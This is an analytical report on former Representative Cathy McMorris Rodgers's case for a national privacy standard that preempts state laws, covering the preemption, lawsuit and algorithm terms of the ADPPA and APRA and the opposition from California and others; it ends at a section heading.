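# Cathy McMorris Rodgers on federal preemption of state privacy and AI laws

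## What McMorris Rodgers said about state laws and a national standard

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from eastern Washington State, served in the U.S. House of Representatives from 2005 to January 2025. She led the Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most federal legislation on consumer privacy and the internet, as its senior minority member in 2021 and 2022 and as its chair in 2023 and 2024. At a breakfast talk in May 2024, she called the chairmanship the highlight of her time in Congress, according to the Ripon Society's *McMorris Rodgers Strikes Upbeat Tone as She Reflects on Her Time* (2024). Committee documents often shorten her name to "Rodgers".

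Throughout this period, McMorris Rodgers wanted Congress to pass one national privacy law to replace the separate laws states were passing. In 2023 she added that Congress should do so before it legislated on AI. A few months after she left Congress, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems, usually called the AI moratorium. The two ideas look similar, and the first way to check how similar they are is to read her own statements.

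### Preemption and the spread of state privacy laws

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, but Congress can choose how much state law a statute displaces. It can set a federal floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed with stricter laws, or a federal ceiling, which is a national standard that states may not exceed. Suppose Congress gave companies 45 days to delete a customer's data on request. California could shorten that to ten days only if the federal law were a floor. A ceiling can raise protection in states with weak laws or none, but lower it in states whose laws are stricter than the federal one.

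Some privacy bills include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue violators without waiting for a regulator or attorney general to act. McMorris Rodgers was wary of such suits and warned in 2023 that plaintiffs' lawyers could abuse parts of her own earlier bill.

The United States has no general federal law on how businesses may use personal data, only statutes covering children's data and particular sectors, such as health care and finance. California passed its own law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which took effect in January 2020. Later that year, its voters strengthened the law by ballot measure and created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. Other states followed. *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation* (2023), a September 2023 Roll Call article reposted by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, explains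 that Congress held dozens of hearings over five years but enacted no general privacy law, largely because members could not agree on whether it should preempt state laws. This disagreement gave states time to pass more privacy laws.

Counts of these laws vary a little. The Roll Call article gave 11. The same month, The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the 'foundation for any AI efforts'* gave 12, based on a tracker kept by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body. McMorris Rodgers counted 18 in May 2024.

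### Her case for a single standard

McMorris Rodgers had made most of her argument by January 2020, the month the CCPA took effect. *Congress Must Act on a Single National Standard for Data Privacy*, a short essay she published that month, predicted that more states would legislate and said the result would be "disastrous for people and small businesses alike". She wrote that because the internet crosses borders, a patchwork of differing state laws could break it into pieces. She also argued that conflicting laws might make it impossible for a company to operate across state lines, that users could not know how companies were collecting their data under 50 different standards, and that firms would pass their compliance costs on to customers.

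Her forecast that more states would act proved right. Her claims about cost are harder to assess because she gave no figures. Her only evidence in the essay was Europe, where she said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, was already raising costs and driving out small firms. But the GDPR is a single regulation for the whole bloc, though national authorities enforce it unevenly, so it is weak evidence about the extra cost of having many rules instead of one. If it hurts small firms, that is mainly a reason to worry about demanding rules, including a demanding national standard.

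McMorris Rodgers returned to cost in her last year in office, this time with a specific example. On 23 May 2024, a subcommittee met to amend and vote on the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), the second of the two privacy bills she negotiated. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup* (2024), she said that the 18 state laws meant 18 different sets of rules for startups and growing small businesses. She also said that a company had told her the week before that it might have to pull out of certain states because it could not comply with their conflicting standards.

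That anecdote is the closest she came to direct evidence of harm from the patchwork, but it is weak evidence. She named neither the company nor the states and, more importantly, did not say which requirements conflicted. Two laws can differ without conflicting. A firm that must answer deletion requests within 45 days in one state and 30 in another can comply with both by answering within 30. Doing so costs money, and finding out what each state requires costs more, but that is a different problem from being unable to obey both laws. She had written about conflict as a possibility in 2020 but was describing it as a fact by 2024. At the Ripon Society breakfast the same month, she asked how a business was supposed to navigate 50 different state laws, though there were not yet 50.

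Her argument about regulatory certainty is related but does not depend on how much compliance costs. A firm may be willing to pay for compliance and still want to know what its duties will be in three years. She called for certainty at an IBM webinar in July 2020, during the debate over coronavirus contact-tracing apps. Route Fifty's *Contact Tracing Demonstrates Need for National Privacy Laws, Lawmaker Says* reports her argument that the internet does not work state by state and privacy law should not either. She also thought the public needed certainty, since people lacked confidence in the apps. She did not show that differences between state laws, rather than the absence of any law in most states, caused that distrust.

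In June 2022 she argued for a national standard on grounds of fairness as well as certainty for business. McMorris Rodgers (2022), in *Opening Statement of Republican Leader Cathy McMorris Rodgers*, told the consumer protection subcommittee that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the first of her two bills, would protect all Americans "regardless of zip code". On 20 July, McMorris Rodgers (2022), in a second *Opening Statement of Republican Leader Cathy McMorris Rodgers*, extended the fairness argument to people who travel across state lines. By September 2023 she was using it to criticize state laws, which she said "fail to adequately protect people's privacy equally".

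This part of her argument has the best factual support. If 18 states had comprehensive privacy laws in May 2024, residents of the other 32 had only the sectoral federal statutes and whatever narrower state rules applied. But this does not fully support her conclusion, because a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, would also have covered those 32 states. A floor would not make protection equal, since Californians could still have more of it. Her argument therefore holds only if equality is worth having even when some people lose stricter rules, or if the federal law is so strong that nobody loses anything. She made the second claim for her 2024 bill, and California's officials disputed it.

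McMorris Rodgers mentioned children in nearly every statement she made on privacy from 2022 on. In her July 2022 remarks, she pointed out that the ADPPA would treat all data about people under 17 as sensitive, and gave the example of a teenage girl whom companies could no longer target with ads for diet products. In the spring of 2023, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at E&C's Sixth Hearing on Data Privacy*, she argued that any law to protect children online had to rest on a comprehensive national standard, because companies would exploit any remaining gaps. In support, she cited a Bloomberg report that TikTok's algorithm kept showing suicide content to vulnerable children. In May 2024 she said that the average American teenager spends 4.8 hours a day on social media, and cited the testimony of a young woman named Ava, who had told the committee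 how platforms used her data against her.

McMorris Rodgers offered more evidence about children than about any other subject, but all of it concerns harm to them rather than state law. It is a reason for Congress to act, though it does not show that a stricter state rule for children would interfere with a national standard.

McMorris Rodgers also argued that Congress should direct federal privacy rulemaking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had begun drafting its own privacy regulations. In spring 2023, she said she wanted the FTC to be the world's leading data protection agency, but "at the direction of Congress", and she objected to its "unilateral" rulemaking. Someone could make this separation-of-powers argument without wanting to preempt state laws. In September 2023, she connected it to the patchwork of state laws by calling the FTC's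 rules "yet another layer" on top of them.

She also said repeatedly that more than 80 percent of Americans agreed with her. In June 2022 she attributed the number to a Morning Consult/Politico survey, which she said measured support for the "key pillars" of the ADPPA. People can support a bill's protections without wanting it to override their own state's law.

### Privacy law before AI law

By early 2023 McMorris Rodgers was connecting privacy to AI. In *Chair Rodgers*, a House Energy and Commerce Committee release from a hearing held before 23 March, she said that companies had to collect personal information responsibly "so artificial intelligence is developed with our values". She expanded on this in recorded remarks to Forum Global's Data Privacy Conference USA on 19 September 2023, a date and venue given in the law firm Akin's *House Energy and Commerce (E&C) Chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers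 (R-WA) Cautions Against* (2023). The previous week Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had gathered technology executives in Washington to discuss AI. McMorris Rodgers worried that lawmakers would lose sight of privacy, which she called "the foundation for any AI efforts". The Record also quotes her on dealing with privacy first: "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation."

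Her spokesman, Sean Kelly, explained her reasoning to Roll Call. He said Schumer's meeting had focused on controls and licensing for AI and had not properly addressed how Americans' personal data was going into AI applications without their knowledge. Developers train generative AI on very large quantities of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet and some of it personal. McMorris Rodgers wanted a data minimization rule, which would limit companies to collecting only the personal data they need for a permitted purpose. The rule would apply when companies collect data, before anyone trains a model on it, whether the data is for AI "or for something else". On this view, a privacy law would also regulate part of AI, and Congress could pass it without first agreeing on what AI is or which uses are dangerous.

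Many Democrats agreed. At a hearing on 18 October 2023, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called privacy legislation the "bedrock" of any AI regulation, according to IAPP. The witnesses disagreed about whether a separate AI law was also needed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thought the ADPPA's protections and existing regulatory powers could provide an adequate baseline without one. Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the FTC, thought Congress would eventually need a comprehensive AI law.

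The claim that privacy is relevant to AI is well founded, but the claim that it has to come first is weaker, because some of the risks have little to do with personal data. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a staff memo for a December hearing, describes one such risk. Students at MIT with no scientific training used chatbots for an hour and learned the names of four viruses that could cause a pandemic, along with ways to obtain them. Data minimization would not reduce that risk. In the September remarks and the press accounts of the hearings that followed, McMorris Rodgers did not explain why rules on such risks should wait for a privacy bill that had been stuck for years.

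### What she said about state AI laws

The committee held several AI hearings that autumn, and she used them to promote the privacy bill. Privacy World (2023) reported that on 18 October she called a national standard the "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future" and data the "lifeblood" of AI. On 14 November she agreed with President Biden that a privacy law was the best way to secure American leadership in AI, but criticized his two-week-old executive order on AI as "unnecessary and duplicative". She preferred a "light touch and market-driven approach", according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023). Axios (2023) reported that she promoted the privacy bill again at a hearing on AI in health care on 29 November. Before the December hearing, she told Axios that "unilateral, one-size-fits-all regulations" might hamper innovation.

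She was objecting to federal action in the two cases where her target is clear, the FTC's rulemaking and Biden's order. Her December remark may also have been about federal action, since she had used the word "unilateral" to describe the FTC. She doesn't complain about state AI laws in any of the hearing accounts. Leibowitz did at the October hearing, where he warned against letting states create their own patchwork of AI laws while the country had no federal privacy law.

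The December staff memo comes closest to linking the patchwork with AI. Her staff wrote that the lack of a uniform national framework had produced a patchwork of rules that was "hampering AI developers, innovators, and creators". They meant differing state privacy laws rather than state AI laws, since the sentence comes under the heading of AI and data privacy and its footnote cites the IAPP's tracker of state privacy legislation. The memo does not propose preempting state laws on AI.

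A search of her statements from 2020 to 2024 found no call to preempt state AI laws specifically. She called for preempting state privacy laws, through bills that also contained some rules on algorithms. She spoke approvingly of those rules. In June 2022 she said the ADPPA would make large technology companies examine how their algorithms might harm people, and in 2023 she again asked for such assessments, with children in mind. A federal law of that kind could displace some state rules on automated systems, depending on its wording, and would put a federal duty in their place. The search relied mostly on press accounts for the AI hearings, so it could have missed a passing remark. It found no statement by her at an AI hearing in 2024.

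The search also found no comments from her since she left Congress about the 2025 moratorium or state AI laws generally, though this part of the search was brief. The latest statement it found from her on preemption was at the May 2024 markup, where she said of the 18 state privacy laws that "our bill would end this patchwork".

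## What her two privacy bills would have preempted and who could sue

McMorris Rodgers said in May 2024 that her bill, the APRA, would end the patchwork of state laws. She was relying on one sentence that barred states from having laws on the subjects the bill covered. A long list of exceptions followed, exempting many state laws by category or by name. The ADPPA had the same structure, and both bills let individuals sue companies. The terms changed between 2022 and 2024, and again in June 2024, when the APRA lost its rules on algorithms.

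### The preemption clauses

The ADPPA would have forbidden any state to "adopt, maintain, enforce, prescribe, or continue in effect" a law "covered by the provisions of this Act", according to the text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) printed after the committee approved the bill in July. A judge would first have asked whether the state rule dealt with something the federal act covered. If it did, the state could have enforced the rule only if it fell within an exception. The act would otherwise have been a federal ceiling, even where a company could easily obey both laws.

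The ADPPA's preemption of state law had 19 exceptions. Most covered a kind of law, such as general consumer protection, civil rights, contract and tort, data breach notices, employee and student privacy, medical records or facial recognition. A few named particular statutes, including Illinois's genetic privacy law and its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 law on fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Another preserved the section of California law that lets residents sue after a data breach. The bill would have preempted most of the rest of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), but it would have let the California Privacy Protection Agency enforce the federal act in the same way that it enforces the CCPA.

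The APRA draft that McMorris Rodgers and Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released on 7 April 2024 had almost the same preemption sentence but narrower exceptions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *To establish protections for covered data of individuals, and for other purposes* exempted 16 categories of state law, but no longer exempted facial recognition laws, the two Illinois statutes or California's data breach section. Instead, it let people claim the Illinois or California remedies in certain federal lawsuits.

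The APRA would have let people in Illinois claim the damages set by Illinois law, but only when a company broke the looser federal rule on biometric data. Illinois allows companies to disclose this data in three situations and to keep it for no more than three years. The APRA would have allowed them to transfer it for seven purposes and keep it for nine purposes, according to EFF's *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA’s Approach to Preemption* (2024), a letter to House members from a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union.

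The APRA also dropped the special clause for the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency could sue in federal court, as could any state office that enforces privacy law, but it could not enforce the federal act through its own administrative cases. In a letter to McMorris Rodgers and Pallone, *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), the agency judged that the June version would preempt nearly every provision of the CCPA and of the Delete Act, which lets California residents tell all registered data brokers at once to delete their data.

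The May draft did not change the preemption clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), an analysis by lawyers at Congress's nonpartisan research arm. McMorris Rodgers changed it in the bill she introduced with Pallone and two other members on 25 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024). The bill added "prohibition, standard, or other provision" to the kinds of state rule it would preempt. It also exempted all state criminal laws, while the April draft had exempted only those unrelated to data privacy or security.

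The June bill also would have set minimum protections for children and teenagers. It would have preempted state laws protecting them only where those laws conflicted with the federal act, and states could have passed stronger ones. McMorris Rodgers had earlier argued that child protection needed a national standard, but the bill she was now sponsoring would have let some differences among state child protection laws remain.

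The reach of these clauses was uncertain. The ADPPA and the April draft each preserved "any statute creating a remedy for civil relief". Read alone, that phrase might save parts of the privacy laws that the main clause preempted. The Congressional Research Service expected litigation over the exceptions, and over whether states could still regulate the small businesses that the APRA exempted.

### Who could sue

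Both bills let individuals sue only over listed violations. Under the April draft, these were transfers of sensitive data without consent, misuse of biometric or genetic data, discriminatory uses of data, refusals to let people see or delete their data, and breaches caused by poor security. The ADPPA's list was broadly similar. Neither list included the general data minimization duty, on which McMorris Rodgers based her case for passing privacy law before AI law. Only the FTC and state officials could have enforced that duty.

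| | ADPPA, July 2022 | APRA, April 2024 | APRA, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spared state laws | 19 items | 16 categories | 16 categories, plus stricter protections for minors |
| Illinois biometric law | Spared | Displaced, but its remedies available | Same as April |
| Start of private lawsuits | Two years after the act took effect | When the act took effect | When the act took effect |
| Money | Compensatory damages | Actual damages; Illinois or California remedies in some cases | Same as April |
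| Notice before suing | To the FTC and state attorney general, who had 60 days to respond | 30 days to the company | 60 days to the company for damages claims |
| Time to cure | 45 days, for injunctions | 30 days, for injunctions | 60 days, for injunctions |
| Forced arbitration barred for | Minors; claims involving gender or partner-based violence, or physical harm | Minors; substantial privacy harm | Same as April |
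| Small businesses | Exempt from private lawsuits below set limits | Exempt from most of the act | Same as April |
| Algorithms | Impact reviews | Impact reviews and an opt-out | Neither |

Under the ADPPA, people would have had to wait about two and a half years after enactment to sue, because the law would have taken effect after 180 days and private lawsuits would have begun two years after that. Under the April draft, they would have had to wait 180 days.

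Both bills included a cure period, which gives a company time to fix a violation. If the company fixed it, a person could not get an injunction, which is a court order to stop the conduct, but could still seek damages. The APRA waived its notice requirements in some cases of substantial privacy harm. Arbitration clauses, common in terms of service, send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Both bills overrode these clauses only for the claims in the table.

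The ADPPA would have exempted a business from private lawsuits if it had less than $25 million in annual revenue, handled the data of fewer than 50,000 people, and earned less than half its revenue from transferring data. The business would still have had to obey much of the act. The APRA went further by excluding small businesses from its definition of a covered entity, provided they did not sell their customers' personal information.

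### The bargain with Cantwell

The ADPPA already contained unusual defenses against opportunistic lawsuits. It made it unlawful for a lawyer to send a company a letter demanding money before the regulators' 60 days were up, and treated any such letter as sent in bad faith. It also required the FTC to study how these letters affected insurance rates and startups.

These defenses did not satisfy McMorris Rodgers. At a hearing in March 2023, she warned that parts of the bill could invite abuse by "plaintiff attorneys" who wanted laws "so stringent so businesses are more likely to be out of compliance", The Record reported. In June, two people familiar with the committee's work told the outlet that the committee was trying to make the bill friendlier to business.

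Thirteen months after her warning, she agreed to a draft that favored plaintiffs more in several ways. It dropped the two-year delay, the 60 days given to regulators and the rule on demand letters. It also widened the ban on forced arbitration from physical harm and certain kinds of violence to substantial privacy harm. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's joint announcement, *Committee Chairs Rodgers, Cantwell Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*, presented the right to sue and recover money as one of the bill's main benefits.

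Small firms also got a much broader exemption, and businesses would no longer have faced Illinois's biometric law as a separate set of duties. Outside the Illinois and California cases, a successful plaintiff could recover only actual losses, which are often small or hard to prove when a company misuses data. McMorris Rodgers's June bill doubled the notice period for damages claims and let courts dismiss some claims when a plaintiff's lawyer had not given notice. These limits are consistent with her 2023 warning, and it is reasonable to infer that she wanted them, but the bill texts do not record who requested them.

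In 2022 Cantwell criticized the ADPPA for having "major enforcement holes", according to the Congressional Research Service. Her own bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, would have let people sue without first giving companies a chance to fix the violation, and would have preempted only state laws that directly conflicted with it. In the APRA she accepted preemption of state laws on every subject the bill covered, with fewer exceptions than the ADPPA had.

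The two chairs seem to have traded a stronger right to sue for broader preemption, but this is also an inference, based on their earlier positions and the draft they agreed on. They said only that the draft struck "a meaningful balance". The inference is supported by the privacy bill that House Republicans drafted without Democrats in the next Congress, which left out the private right of action, as IAPP noted.

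The April draft would also have ended the FTC's privacy rulemaking on the day the act became law, as McMorris Rodgers had wanted. She had attacked the rulemaking as unilateral.

### The rules on algorithms and their removal

Until June 2024, the APRA also included modest regulation of AI. The April draft defined a "covered algorithm" as a computational process, including one based on machine learning, that used personal data to make a decision or help a person make one. This included systems that rank or recommend content.

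Its first set of duties concerned impact reviews. A company with at least $250 million in annual revenue and very large holdings of personal data would have had to make a yearly assessment of any such algorithm that posed a consequential risk of certain harms, including harm to minors, unfair treatment in housing, jobs, health care or credit, and disparate impact by race, sex or political party registration. The company would have had to describe the algorithm's purpose, training data and outputs, and explain how it was reducing the risks. Developers, including smaller ones that the act covered, would have had to evaluate an algorithm's design before deploying it. Companies would have had to submit all of these reviews to the FTC but could have chosen whether to publish a summary. Individuals could not have sued over a missing or poor review.

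The second duty was new in the APRA. Anyone using a covered algorithm to make or help make a "consequential decision" would have had to tell the people affected and let them opt out. These decisions included ones about housing, employment, education, health care, insurance and credit. People could have sued a company that ignored their choice. The duty would have applied to any "entity", which, read literally, included even the small businesses that the rest of the bill exempted.

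This right was more limited for job applicants. It applied only to consequential decisions that used "covered data", and the draft defined that term to exclude information an employer held only for a job application. An employer who screened applicants using only their application forms would probably not have had to offer them an opt-out, but one who added data from elsewhere might have.

The May draft weakened the opt-out by excusing companies when honoring it would be prohibitively costly or technologically impracticable. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) omitted both algorithm sections from a draft dated 20 June. The bill McMorris Rodgers introduced five days later also lacked them, along with the definition of a covered algorithm and the separate ban on discriminatory uses of personal data.

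### A Colorado renter

The effect is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose that in mid-2024 a large property company in Colorado used its own software to score a rental applicant, with data it had collected itself. (If it had bought a report from a tenant-screening firm, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would have governed much of the process, and the APRA largely deferred to that act.)

The renter could already use the Colorado Privacy Act, in force since July 2023, to opt out of some automated profiling for housing decisions. She could not sue under it, since only state and local prosecutors enforce it. Colorado had also just passed an AI law, SB 24-205, which required impact assessments for AI used in consequential decisions, including housing decisions. It was then due to take effect in February 2026.

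If the April draft had been in force, the company would have had to tell her how the algorithm affected its decision and what outcomes were possible, and then let her opt out. If it refused, she could have given 30 days' notice and sued in federal court, though an arbitration clause might have stopped her unless she could show substantial privacy harm. She would probably have lost the state opt-out, but this would arguably have been a good trade, since she would have gained a similar right she could enforce herself.

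The June bill would have given a Colorado renter no right to opt out of the algorithm and no discrimination claim under the act itself. She could still have challenged a discriminatory refusal under state civil rights laws or federal fair housing law, which the bill would have left in place. It would have preempted state laws "covered by" its provisions, and it was unclear whether that included Colorado's opt-out, since the bill had no provisions on automated decisions.

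### Whether the bill still reached state AI rules

The coalition had examined this risk in its letter of 17 June, when the algorithm sections were still in the public draft. It argued that the bill could preempt Colorado's AI law because that law required assessments describing an AI system's data, purpose, training and testing, which the APRA also covered. It thought the bill could similarly threaten draft California rules that would let people opt out of automated decisions about housing, jobs and financial services.

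The coalition thought the exceptions might not save state AI laws from preemption. Impact assessments cover many harms besides discrimination, so a court might not treat a law requiring them as a civil rights law. The consumer protection exception applied only to laws "of general applicability", which might exclude a statute about AI. The signers also noted that courts usually presume a federal statute does not displace state law, but that the Supreme Court does not apply this presumption when the statute includes an express preemption clause. Companies and states would have had to settle the question law by law, and courts might have disagreed with one another.

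Three days later, the sections on which EFF and its allies had based the Colorado argument were gone, which should have made stand-alone AI laws safer from preemption. The June bill's longer list of displaced "provisions" does not change that, because it added kinds of legal rule but kept the same subject-matter test, "covered by". The 20 June draft still required large companies to conduct privacy impact assessments, but these concerned risks to personal data. It would be hard to argue that they covered the same subject as a state law on biased decisions by AI.

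The opt-outs in state privacy laws were more vulnerable to preemption. The June bill still regulated how companies could process personal data and which uses people could refuse. A company could have argued that Congress had chosen the permitted opt-outs and that a state could not add one for automated decisions. The counterargument was that the bill did not cover automated decisions because it had no rule on them. Both readings are plausible, and no court ever had to decide between them. If the company's reading had won, Colorado residents would have lost their right to opt out of automated decisions, with no federal protection to replace it.

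Every version of the APRA would have left some state AI laws in place. The bill regulated personal data, and even the April draft's definition of an algorithm covered only those that used such data. For example, it would have had little or no overlap with a state law requiring developers to test whether powerful models could help with biological weapons. The 2025 AI moratorium, by contrast, targeted regulation of AI itself.

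## Why California and Republican leaders opposed the bills

Neither of McMorris Rodgers's privacy bills reached a vote of the full House. In 2022, California officials opposed the ADPPA because it would preempt their state's law, and then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat, sided with them. In 2024, House Republican leaders stopped the APRA, and the only specific objection they made publicly was to its private right of action.

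### The 2022 committee vote and Pelosi's objection

The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA 53 to 2 on 20 July 2022. It was the first comprehensive privacy bill to get through a House committee, according to Curi's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. The committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022) shows 24 Republicans in favor and none against. Steve Scalise, a committee member who helped stop the APRA two years later, has no recorded vote. The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were both California Democrats.

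Earlier in the meeting, Eshoo had proposed keeping any state privacy law whose protection for consumers was "greater than the protection provided by this Act" (*Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2022). She said this would help every state and was not a special exception for California, according to IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*. The committee rejected the amendment 48 to 8 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet*, 2022). The eight supporters included all seven Californians on the committee.

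Five of those Californians still voted for the bill, but their support was conditional. Doris Matsui said she was voting for it only to allow further discussion and would oppose it on the House floor unless it changed.

Frank Pallone, who chaired the committee at the time, opposed making the bill a floor that states could exceed because it could then lose its Republican votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections*. Two Republicans, Fred Upton and Billy Long, said at the markup that they would reconsider their support if the preemption terms changed. Pallone and McMorris Rodgers had instead offered California the clause letting its privacy agency enforce the federal act.

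That did not satisfy the agency. Its board voted unanimously on 28 July to oppose the bill, and in August it wrote to Pelosi and the House Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) called the bill a "false choice", because Congress could give other Americans privacy rights without taking stronger ones from Californians. Ten days later, 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups urged Pelosi to hold a vote, in EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). (EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.)

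Pelosi announced on 1 September that she did not support the bill as written. She said it did not "guarantee the same essential consumer protections" as California law and that states must be free to respond to new technology, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). She promised to keep working with Pallone on California's concerns. McMorris Rodgers replied that California, "the home of Big Tech", "should not be dictating privacy and data security rules" for everyone else, as quoted in Duball's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. Pelosi never scheduled a vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

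Nancy Pelosi's refusal to hold a vote stopped the bill in the House, but it might have failed in the Senate anyway. Maria Cantwell, whose committee would have handled it there, thought its enforcement terms were too weak.

### California's case for a floor

Governor Newsom and Attorney General Bonta (2023) restated California's case in February 2023, when they expected the committee to reintroduce the ADPPA. In a letter with the state's privacy agency, they compared the bill with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the 1996 law behind the federal health privacy rule. That rule displaces only state laws that are "contrary" to it, so California could keep a stricter medical privacy law, which it extended in 2013 to businesses offering software that stores medical information. The maker of a fitness app that records a user's diabetes diagnosis now has duties under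 California law that it might not have under HIPAA, which mainly covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors.

Opponents also argued that a ceiling would leave the law "frozen in time" until Congress amended it, which often takes a long time. In 2024 EFF and its allies cited the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which they said Congress had not substantively updated since. In 2022 the more immediate risk was to pending state bills. *Analysis and Recommended Agency Position on Federal Legislation, H.R. 8152* (Mahoney, 2022), a memo to the California agency's board, listed bills on children's data, smart speakers and in-car cameras that the ADPPA would probably have preempted.

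California's 2020 ballot measure also lets the legislature amend the state's privacy law only in ways that further its privacy purpose, so weakening the law would take another ballot measure. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the measure, called this the most important difference between the two laws. But two EPIC officials, Fitzgerald and Butler (2022), pointed out in *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* that a later Congress could preempt California with a weaker law whether or not the ADPPA passed, because the state's rule doesn't bind Congress.

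The best-developed reply to the HIPAA comparison was *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It argued that HIPAA and similar laws govern single sectors, while the ADPPA would have covered nearly the whole economy. It quoted Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, who said floors are hard to administer because someone has to compare many provisions and decide which law is stronger overall. It is not obvious, for instance, whether a law that lets people opt out of automated decisions gives "greater" protection than one that makes companies test their algorithms for bias, and Eshoo's amendment did not say who would decide.

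Still, HIPAA is good evidence against McMorris Rodgers's warning that differing state laws could make it impossible to operate across state lines. Hospitals, insurers and software firms have worked for two decades under both a federal health privacy rule and stricter state laws. HIPAA is much less informative about her complaint that complying with differing laws costs more.

As a compromise, privacy lawyer Kirk Nahra suggested to IAPP in 2022 that the federal law could act as a ceiling for five or ten years, after which states could go further.

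### Whether the federal bills were stronger than every state law

McMorris Rodgers tried to avoid the argument over floors and ceilings by saying in April 2024 that the APRA would set protections "stronger than any state law on the books", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Spokesman Review*. Nine days after the draft came out, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) answered that the bill would weaken or eliminate many protections Californians already had.

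The most detailed comparisons of the federal bills with California law date from 2022 and cover the ADPPA, but the APRA kept much of its design. EPIC and two other advocacy groups compared the ADPPA with California law on 25 points and rated the federal bill stronger on 14, about equal on nine, and weaker on two. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022) changed many of those ratings in California's favor. Both sides had a stake in the result, since EPIC wanted the bill to pass and the California group was defending a law it had campaigned for.

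The ADPPA was stronger than California law on data minimization. California let a company collect what was reasonably necessary for a purpose the company itself had chosen and disclosed. A flashlight app could therefore disclose that it collected location data for advertising and leave users to opt out of the sale of that data. Under the ADPPA, the app could have collected location data only if it needed the data to work as a flashlight or for another purpose listed in the bill. Californians for Consumer Privacy objected that the list included targeted advertising. Brookings answered that the advertising provision covered only data a company had already collected for another permitted purpose, and that people could opt out of the ads. In October 2022, the California agency proposed rules tying data collection to what consumers would reasonably expect, which would have narrowed the gap.

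Both federal bills also gave people more grounds to sue than California's privacy law, which allows private lawsuits only over data breaches. Each bill allowed suits over breaches and other violations, though not over the data minimization duty.

California had a stronger case on automated decisions. Its law required the state privacy agency to write rules letting people opt out of them and learn about the logic behind them. The ADPPA had no such opt-out, though it did require impact assessments and ban discriminatory uses of data, which California's privacy law did not. Among advocates, EPIC thought the ADPPA would leave the state opt-out in place, while Mahoney thought the bill would remove it.

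The opt-out in the APRA's April draft closed most of this gap. California's rules were still in draft, so McMorris Rodgers had a reasonable case on this point when she made her claim. She no longer had one by late June, because her bill had lost the opt-out.

Her claim is therefore defensible if she meant that the April draft was stronger overall than any one state's law. According to Brookings, some privacy scholars who wanted to leave room for state laws, including Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, had thought the same of the ADPPA. If she meant that no one would lose any protection, her claim is wrong, because even the bill's supporters had found points on which California's law was stronger.

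### Three groups of opponents in 2024

Three groups that wanted incompatible changes opposed the APRA. On 8 May 2024, Bonta and 14 other attorneys general asked Congress to drop the preemption language, according to Thompson Coburn's *Fifteen Attorneys General Ask Congress Not to Replace State Privacy Laws* (2024). They included the attorneys general of Illinois, New York and Pennsylvania.

Business groups thought the bill did not preempt enough state law. United for Privacy, a coalition that included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, wrote to McMorris Rodgers and Pallone on 10 June asking for full preemption. It said the lack of a national standard could cost small businesses up to $200 billion over ten years, according to Roll Call's *Tech groups call for preempting state laws in privacy bill*. Carl Holshouser of TechNet, a trade group in the coalition, complained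 that the draft still allowed California's privacy law, Illinois's biometric law and a Washington State law on health data. The Chamber also wanted Congress to bar private lawsuits and loosen the data minimization rules.

Civil rights groups were the last to turn against the APRA. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had helped produce the 2022 chart favorable to the ADPPA. On 24 June 2024, after the House committee cut the APRA's sections on discrimination and algorithms, the Lawyers' Committee recommended a vote against the bill. The next day, 55 organizations asked the House committee to postpone the markup and threatened to oppose the bill unless those protections were restored, according to The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled*.

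IAPP thought the cuts arguably favored Republican positions. If McMorris Rodgers hoped they would win over her party's leaders, they did not, and she lost allies on the other side because of them.

### The canceled markup, 25 to 27 June 2024

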